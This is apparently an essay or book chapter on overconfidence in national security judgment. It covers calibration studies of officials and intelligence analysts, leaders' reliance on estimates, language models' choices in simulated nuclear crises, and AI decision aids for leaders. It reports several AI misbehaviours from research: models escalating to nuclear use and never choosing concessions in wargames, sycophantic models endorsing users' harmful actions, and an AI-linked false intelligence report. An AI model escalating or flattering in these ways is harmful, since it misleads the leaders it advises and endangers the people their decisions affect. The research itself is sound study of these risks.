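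Suppose three people judge the same ten statements, six of which are true, and each person gives all ten the same probability.

| Probability given to every statement | Score for each true statement | Score for each false statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first person correctly thinks the statements are more likely to be true than false, but still scores worse than the third, who claims to know nothing. The second is perfectly calibrated but lacks what researchers call discrimination, the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

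### Quick judgments by 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, is the largest public study of officials' calibration. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. About three-quarters were serving officers. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

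The officials were far too certain. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true about 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled it out. If they had been less certain of every answer, 96 percent of them would have scored better.

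Friedman compared the officials with 775 members of the public who had taken the same survey as one of the American classes, and the two groups did about equally well. In both, statements called 80 percent likely were true 55 percent of the time. The figure was 75 percent in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited more than 2,000 volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers answered different questions, so this comparison is less direct, but it shows that people can be much better calibrated about world politics than these officials were.

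Friedman also found that the officials leaned towards believing whatever statement he showed them. He gave some of them a statement and others its opposite. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

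He thinks a similar tendency may have misled American analysts in 2002. They concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, when the tubes were for rockets. He recommends that analysts divide probability among all plausible explanations instead of judging one at a time.

One weakness of the main result is that the officials' tens of thousands of judgments covered only a few hundred questions. People who write quizzes tend to pick surprising facts, and a list full of them would make even a sensible official look overconfident. Friedman got similar results from almost any subset of the questions, but that doesn't rule out a problem with the whole list. The test with opposite statements is more robust, because if a fact makes one version surprising, the opposite version is unsurprising.

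Being too certain also differs from overrating one's own side, because it can prevent a war as well as cause one. Suppose a government values victory at 100, defeat at −200 and staying out at 0, so that attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above two in three. If it thinks the chance is 90 percent when it is really 57 percent, correcting the error prevents a war. Now suppose it values defeat at only −25, so that attacking is worthwhile above 20 percent. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent when it is really 32 percent, correcting the error leads it to attack.

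The tendency to believe statements probably favours war if leaders usually ask whether their own attack will succeed, but it is fairly small. If two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 110 percent, their optimism would rule out a settlement only if they expected the war to cost less than a tenth of what was at stake.

Only about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, though the officials were even more overconfident about those. The officials answered quickly, mostly about current facts, and had nothing to decide, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition matters because first impressions influence later analysis, and because leaders often don't do much analysis. His example is the Bush administration's assumption that American forces could easily stabilize Iraq. His argument is plausible, but the survey cannot show how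 much of the overconfidence would remain after further analysis and debate with colleagues.

### Forecasts from real intelligence work

Intelligence analysts have time to work and colleagues to argue with, and some are not overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In 94 percent of the forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50 percent. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240.

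The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes could greatly improve the calibration by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent. They suspect the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the questions may have been easy. More than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, and 96 percent looked less than a year ahead. The best teams in the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped run, scored about as well over similar periods. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes scored 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. Forecasts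 in the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. This weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it, since a key judgment may also be an easy one.

American records look worse. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined 199 testable judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent were correct overall, but according to his online appendix, only 39 percent were correct in 1957, compared with 92 percent in 1960. Of the 14 events given a 100 percent chance in 1957 and 1958, only six happened. From 1960 onwards, 29 out of 31 did.

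Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their failures. His appendix considers other explanations, such as new satellites and staff changes. The satellites mostly photographed other countries' programmes, not those where the estimates had improved. The board that supervised the estimates had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958, although accuracy rose sharply between those years. However, the records of junior analysts are missing. The bad early results also come from only two years, so a single mistaken view about how fast nuclear weapons would spread could account for many of them.

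Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, studied 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The events happened much less often than the reports suggested. Of the 24 forecasts the analysts put at around 70 percent, only a third came true. A prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet points on the same questions, was more accurate.

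Some of this error may have come from the readers. Their interpretations of the reports correlated strongly with what they already believed (0.52), and their own forecasts were more accurate than those they attributed to the reports. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what readers would conclude from the reports than about the people who wrote them.

The table compares the intelligence records by the typical gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened.

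| Judgments | Typical gap | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian forecasts, 2005–11 | 13 percentage points | Too little certainty |
| American judgments about nuclear intentions, 1957–58 | 43 points | Too much certainty, mostly that countries would seek weapons |
| American judgments about nuclear intentions, 1960–66 | 11 points | No large error in one direction |
| American reports, 2012–14 | 31 points | Events happened less often than the reports implied |

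The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most, but they do show that not everyone who works in national security is overconfident. Specialists who write down clear forecasts, expect to be questioned about them and look only a few months ahead can be well calibrated or even too cautious. Officials who answer quickly about subjects outside their own field are much too certain. A leader in a crisis is probably more like the second group, though with better information and far more reason to be careful.

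Good average scores may not help much with war, because wars are rare. Tetlock and Mellers note that a forecaster whose only error was missing a third world war should not expect much praise. If an analyst makes 1,000 forecasts and gives a 1 percent chance to a major war that then breaks out, that error adds less than 0.001 to the analyst's average Brier score.

### How far training helps

Friedman tested whether a warning could reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, he gave 689 randomly chosen officials a text explaining that earlier participants had been too certain and that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been more cautious. The officials spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the text, an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation.

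The improvement is large for a two-minute warning, but officials who read it still scored worse on average than if they had answered "50 percent" every time. About 91 percent of the improvement came from extra caution, so they became only slightly better at telling true statements from false ones. Their answers averaged 23 points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 points for officials who did not read the warning. This is like saying 73 percent instead of 78 percent, a small correction given that statements officials called 80 percent likely were true only 55 percent of the time. Lowering an estimate from 78 to 73 percent would change a decision to attack only if the chance of success needed to justify the attack lay between those figures.

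Longer training may do more than Friedman's warning. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training, and they did significantly better than the others. Across the tournament, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among those who had both training and a team. Megan Kelly and David Mandel found that a course of six videos improved intelligence analysts' accuracy. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so he could not tell whether the effect of his warning would last.

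The same warning would have done harm in Ottawa, where the analysts needed to be more certain. An organization therefore has to measure its errors before it tries to correct them. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Lack of time is a poor excuse for not measuring errors, at least with surveys like Friedman's, because running one and giving everyone their results took about twenty minutes per class.

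### From the estimate to the decision

A good estimate doesn't help a leader who misunderstands it. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to the journalist Peter Wyden's history of the invasion, their officers put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but the report that went to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed.

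Experienced analysts have the same trouble with vague language. In Stastny and Lehner's study, two or more readers interpreted 83 of the forecasts, and for 22 of these their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. One reader could therefore think an event was likely while a colleague with the same report thought it was not.

Numbers can also change what officials choose. In 2017 Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published experiments in which national security professionals considered risky actions. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support the actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read probabilities in words. But when participants made estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. Friedman's later, larger study found that officials were also overconfident when they used words.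 Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

Leaders may not use intelligence estimates at all. In *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American leaders under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union. In an article on the same three cases, based on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, she finds that leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their impressions of the people they met. Intelligence organizations knew how to count an adversary's weapons and mostly inferred its intentions from them.

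After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler was a man "who could be relied upon" to keep his word. That winter, intelligence reports suggested that Hitler was considering an attack on the West. They alarmed the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, but Chamberlain doubted them and preferred the reassuring messages of his ambassador in Berlin. He changed his mind only in March 1939, when Hitler broke his personal promise by occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia. In April 1938, the British chiefs of staff had estimated that Germany would not be ready to fight before January 1942.

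Reagan also trusted his impressions. By mid-1988 he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had decided that Soviet intentions had changed. They had seen Soviet troops begin to leave Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev propose major reforms at home, but Reagan also repeatedly cited his private meetings with Gorbachev. American intelligence agencies described Gorbachev's conciliatory policy as a tactic in their estimates, and did not change their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that Reagan "essentially ignored" the estimates. Caspar Weinberger, who was defense secretary until 1987 and had met the Soviet leaders much less often, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions.

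Yarhi-Milo does not judge which observers were right. With hindsight, Chamberlain's impressions were badly misleading and Reagan's were sound, but two leaders are far too few to show whether personal meetings are a good guide. Following the formal estimates would not have helped either leader much. In 1938 the chiefs of staff also doubted that Germany wanted all of Czechoslovakia, and American intelligence analysts were slower than Reagan to recognize that Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Chamberlain should have taken the reports of that winter more seriously, but understanding Hitler sooner would probably have brought war sooner, as argued in the earlier discussion of 1939.

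Leaders have some reason to trust their own judgment of a rival. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, said he had to allow that a president who had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, might understand him better than the analysts did. Intelligence estimates also have to address what leaders want to know, and missile counts were little help to Carter and Reagan in working out what the Soviets wanted. Better-calibrated analysts would be most useful on matters that leaders cannot judge by meeting a rival, such as how long a war will last or whether other states will join it. Leaders tend to judge a rival's intentions themselves, so they would need training too. But they rarely put probabilities on their impressions, so it is very hard to measure their calibration or tell whether training would improve it.

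## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can ask a language model for a forecast at every turn of an imaginary crisis, which they cannot do with leaders in a real one. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting words in enormous amounts of human writing. Much of that writing is about war, so the models may have picked up human errors from it.

In the usual design, a model plays a state's government. Researchers describe a crisis, and the model picks a move from a fixed list and gives its reasons. A program then works out what happens and starts the next turn. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues began this line of work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They found that all five models they tested escalated to some degree and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

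### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed study so far is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a race for scarce minerals, a test of an alliance and a plot to overthrow the government.

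On every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move and privately chose one, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time. Payne gave the models 30 options described in words and assigned each a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. All-out conventional war had a value of 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

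At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached strategic nuclear threats. Strategic nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The program sometimes simulated an accident by raising a nuclear-level move one to three steps, and it did this to two moves by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme (950 and 725). No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

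Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves. The rate was even lower after an actual nuclear strike, though Payne reports it as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 out of 28) in another.

### How the models misread each other

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
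| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |

The models' biases differed. GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint, which Payne compares to wishful thinking before the First World War. Gemini expected too much aggression, the error that Jervis thought more common among governments. Claude erred in both directions, and its errors almost cancelled out.

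Payne also reports that when the models underestimated an opponent, they did so by 135 to 179 points on average, which he calls optimism bias. But this average covers only the forecasts that were too low, so even an unbiased forecaster would appear to underestimate its opponents. Only the overall bias in the table shows whether the models tended to do so. The scale is also very uneven. A diplomatic protest and all-out conventional war are 97 points apart, while all-out conventional war and a limited nuclear strike are 350 apart, so the averages depend heavily on how well the models predicted nuclear moves.

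Some of the worst prediction errors came just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was about a point from victory with two turns left and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead made a strategic nuclear threat (850) and won. In another, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war because it expected its much stronger nuclear forces to deter GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725), which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war.

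Claude had noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's restraint, but Claude's forecast did not account for this possibility. Acheson made a similar mistake about Japan in 1941.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents took the accidents as signs of aggression or unreliability, which Payne considers a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error. That judgment is a little harsh, because the chance of an accident on a nuclear-level move was at most 15 percent and the opponent saw only the result. Intent was usually the more likely explanation, though the opponents were wrong not to consider an accident.

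Probably few of these errors were decisive in causing escalation. Since the side that escalated further gained territory, a model that foresaw a nuclear strike would have had a reason to strike just as hard. GPT-5.2 often recognized that opponents were exploiting its restraint but held back anyway. Better forecasts might have changed who won, but probably would not have made the games much more peaceful.

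### Deadlines

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's average move was 78 without a deadline and 200 with one. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight deadline games. The average moves of Claude and Gemini hardly changed, but Claude's record fell from six wins out of six to two out of six.

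On the last turn of the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind, and the winner would take everything. It wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then made a limited strike and won. Jervis attributes most wars to pessimistic gambles of this kind.

However, the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. One of the deadline scenarios told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

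### Gambling to avoid a loss

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) had earlier tested whether models share the human tendency to take more risks when facing a loss. Five models chose 25 times in each situation between three options with the same average value: a certain 0.5, an even chance of 1, or a one-in-four chance of 2. The amounts were gains in one version and losses in the other.

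In a maritime crisis, the models chose a risky option 76 percent of the time when facing a loss and 45 percent when facing a gain. In a border dispute, the figures were 75 and 32 percent. In a dispute over a trade route, the models took risks slightly less often when facing a loss (12 percent) than when facing a gain (18 percent). Nearly all the risks they took were moderate. Across the geopolitical scenarios, the models chose to escalate, the riskiest option, in only 13 of 965 decisions, and 12 of those came from a French version of the border dispute.

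When Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared, so it seems to come from the language of the scenarios. But some of it may not be a bias. In a sports scenario with two minutes left, the models chose the riskiest play 86 percent of the time when they were 15 points behind and 1 percent when the game was tied. A good coach would also take a big risk when 15 points behind, because small gains would not be enough to catch up. A state about to lose a crisis may be in the same position.

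### Simple changes to the instructions

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment to see how easily a user could reduce escalation. One small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version ten times.

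| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's output | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| A summary of research on escalation, about 50 words long | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to write out a plan balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to write out ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a research summary warning that adversaries might misinterpret its actions helped least. Making it write out a plan helped more, and with the de-escalation instruction, the model never used nuclear weapons.

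Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user can make the model they tested much less aggressive. Because the experiment measured only escalation and not whether the nations achieved their goals, it does not show that the model judged its rivals any better. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate will probably find some even when its rival is an aggressor who will exploit them.

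### Recommending a course of action

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by asking them to recommend a decision rather than play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

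The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers on escalation. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never recommended it.

The models gave the same answer on all five attempts at an escalation question only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of it may be appropriate. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three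 models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

### Why the results conflict

Different model versions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because three of the tests included GPT-5.2. In the third, reported in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory. The models were told that the leadership expected to win, and their instructions did not mention civilians.

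| Test | What GPT-5.2 did | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Led a state through a long crisis | In 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Advised on one move that would win at no risk | In 93–100% of answers, depending on the version |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended one of five options in a realistic scenario | In under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95 percent of games would include one. At 2 percent, nearly half would. The models could therefore produce Payne's headline figure while avoiding nuclear use on most turns.

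The goals that researchers set also seem to matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let models choose their own goals and describe their own moves. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after one received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The study had only a few runs, and its game differed from Payne's in other ways. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations of a war between the United States and China in which the models received military doctrine and historical cases and had to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use was usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

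Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Training is a plausible cause, but it cannot explain why the same model behaves so differently from test to test. The rules of the simulation cannot explain everything either. In Payne's tournament, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration, while two copies of Claude were using them by the fourth turn.

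Small changes in wording can have large effects. When the state was already winning and did not need to launch nuclear weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch 40 percent of the time in English, but never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93 percent. The rate was 37 percent when the question was in English but the model was told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims.

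Results also conflict on how the country a model is assigned to play affects its recommendations. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the newer benchmark, models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States. The earlier benchmark tested different models and covered foreign policy more broadly.

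There is little evidence about models released since mid-2026. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, tested several, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, in small informal experiments. In one, an enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it was a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when it would kill Chinese civilians, 13 when they were French and none when they were American. Another new model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not show this pattern. The Sonnet 5.5 result suggests that a new model's advice can still depend on a country's name, although the choice is a moral one and so does not reveal a false belief.

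### Playing a state and advising a leader

These studies don't directly show how well a model would judge a human adversary. Payne's models were forecasting each other, and neither his study nor the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues compared models with people in the same situation. Jensen and colleagues discuss an earlier wargame about a US-China crisis, in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national security experts. Even where models and people make the same error, the causes may differ. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game. The model seemed to be repeating history, and a model that produces a spiral may likewise be repeating what was in the books it was trained on.

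When a model plays a state, its choices take effect immediately, but a leader advised by a model can question the advice, compare it with other sources or ignore it. To find out whether a model helps, researchers would have to give its forecasts to some decision-makers and not others, and compare what they decide. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames run with language models should not inform policy without a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that outsiders can check. In this view, the proper use of these wargames for now is to look for failures in models that might influence decisions.

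A model that plays poorly could still be a useful adviser, because forecasting well and choosing well are different skills. Claude Sonnet 4 made the most accurate forecasts in Payne's tournament, yet it made strategic nuclear threats in 64 percent of its games. A leader could use such a model's forecasts without copying its moves, but nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to do so.

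## AI reasoning aids for leaders: what they could and could not prevent

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that do what people tell them. According to *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, this is the main goal AI developers now pursue in practice. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks they can achieve it. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he describes AI that follows the words and intent of its instructions and reports faithfully on what it has seen and done. He expects AI to do a great deal of good but does not think a good outcome is guaranteed.

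An AI that faithfully follows orders may follow terrible ones, so much of the danger lies with whoever gives them. A government might use such a system to attack a rival, or a president might use it to stay in office for life. Some researchers hope that AI can help with this problem too. An AI reasoning aid helps a decision-maker forecast, test assumptions or see another side's view, but leaves the decision to the person. Aids that improve judgment could prevent many catastrophic orders if those orders mostly come from bad judgment, but far fewer if they mostly come from clashing interests or promises that nobody can enforce.

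### The proposals

The broadest proposal is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Some of the proposed tools, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, would help people understand a fast-changing situation. Others would help rivals negotiate agreements and check compliance.

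Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want these tools built sooner than companies would build them on their own. When AI is improving quickly, a head start of a few months could mean having a protective tool before the danger it protects against. They suggest, for example, that people collect datasets of identified mistakes, which developers could use to build aids for decision-makers. This would be hard to do for wars, because historians disagree about which decisions were mistakes. Anyone labelling the decisions of July 1914 would have to choose between the accounts of Fischer, Copeland and Van Evera.

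Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes what such tools might look like. With "ambient superforecasting", a user could type in a question about the future, as in a web search, and get an estimate as good as those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. "Scenario planning on tap" would let the user explore where different courses of action might lead. Forethought also wants everyone to have professional-grade political analysis drawn from public sources, so that people can see when someone is acting selfishly. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* adds "guardian angels", which would run in the background and warn people who are about to do something they might regret.

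Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes two ways fast progress in AI could lead to war. In the first, there is no peaceful arrangement that every side has reason to keep. In the second, there is one, but leaders fail to reach it because they misunderstand their position, hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or cannot build trust in something unfamiliar quickly enough. Aids for individual leaders can help mainly in the second case, because if no such arrangement exists, a leader who sees the situation clearly will recognize that.

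### What the hope depends on

For reasoning aids to prevent many catastrophes, five things have to be true:

1. Many of the catastrophes would come from decisive errors, so that a correct belief would have changed the leader's choice.
2. The aids can find and correct those errors.
3. Leaders heed the corrections.
4. The aids do not introduce worse errors of their own.
5. Better judgment does not make aggressors more dangerous.

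If error is decisive in half of all catastrophes, AI aids can correct half of those errors, and leaders heed 40 percent of the corrections, then the aids avert one catastrophe in ten (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10). These figures are invented, but counts of wars suggest that error is decisive in about half of cases at most. If it is decisive in only a tenth, the same aids avert 2 percent of catastrophes.

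The net benefit of the aids is the harm they prevent minus the harm they cause. If they prevent ten catastrophes out of a hundred but cause four through new errors and three by helping aggressors, the net reduction is three catastrophes.

Multiplying averages probably also overstates the benefit, because leaders may be least willing to give up the errors that are easiest to find. Suppose half of the decisive errors are motivated, like the Bush administration's low estimate of what occupying Iraq would cost. An aid can identify 80 percent of these because the evidence is available, but leaders accept only 10 percent of the corrections. The other half concern things a rival is hiding. An aid can identify only 20 percent of those, but leaders accept 70 percent of the corrections. The averages are still 50 and 40 percent, but the aids now avert 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7), or about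 5.5 percent of catastrophes instead of 10.

### How well AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, compares language models' forecasts with people's. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The models had been improving steadily, and if that trend continued, they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. The best models may therefore now be about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

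The officials in Friedman's survey had an average score of 0.280, but the scores are not directly comparable because the officials answered different questions, quickly and from memory. Still, a leader who relies on intuition could gain a lot from an aid like this, probably more than from Friedman's two-minute warning.

A model that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate about war. Most crises also depend on what a few people privately intend, and even a model trained on all public text would not have that information.

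An aid also has to improve the judgment of the person using it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Those with an advanced model were 23 percent more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no forecasts. The researchers instructed one version of the advanced model to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). Both versions helped, and when the researchers left out one unusual question, the improvement was 43 percent with the good version and 28 percent with the bad one.

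This suggests that talking a question through may help even when the advice is poor. But the participants had no policy to defend and no rival trying to deceive them.

Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, argues that strategic catastrophes come less from pure irrationality than from overconfidence in simple ideas of how a war will go. He expects AI to be most useful for mapping the ways a crisis could develop, and he thinks prediction is the wrong test of its value. One model might estimate how well each side's forces would fight, another how the adversary sees the situation, and another how the war could end. Together they could cover millions of scenarios, far more than the handful a human staff examines.

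A map of this kind could easily correct a common mistake, leaving out an option. Almost any current model would have noticed the option missing from the British memorandum on the Seistan railway. However, a map can also omit options. In Payne's simulated crises, the models had eight kinds of concession available and never used any of them.

### Would leaders listen?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders trust themselves too much to follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. The argument is meant to reassure readers that AI will not talk a president into a nuclear war, but the same self-confidence could just as easily lead a president to ignore an AI that recommends peace.

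Human advisers can already struggle to influence leaders' decisions. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* observes that the United States had excellent intelligence during the 2026 war with Iran and relied on it for its strikes, yet the intelligence agencies seemed to have little influence on White House decisions. Leaders may likewise use AI to carry out decisions they have already made. However, Jost and colleagues found that presidents' choices did shift with the views of the advisers in the room.

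Political leaders can easily hear an objection as disloyalty, because they have usually reached the top by trusting their own judgment when others doubted them, and they have real enemies who want them to fail. An AI has no career to protect and belongs to no faction, so a leader might take bad news from it more calmly than from a minister. But an obedient AI will also stop raising objections if the leader tells it to.

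Models often agree with their users without being told to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable answers as better and trusted the model more.

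Quarrels between friends differ greatly from quarrels between states, but the pattern resembles the spiral model, in which each side is sure of its own innocence. A leader who describes a crisis to an agreeable model will describe it from one side. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". That apparent objectivity may make a leader less likely to suspect flattery than Chamberlain would have been with a friendly ambassador.

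A president's staff could check for some of this by adapting Friedman's test with opposite statements. They could ask a model how likely it is that an incident was deliberate, ask separately how likely it is that it was an accident, and see whether the answers total more than 100 percent. They could also swap the countries' names or describe the crisis as the rival would. These checks take little effort, but they are unlikely to be run unless someone wants the results.

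### When the aid is wrong

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

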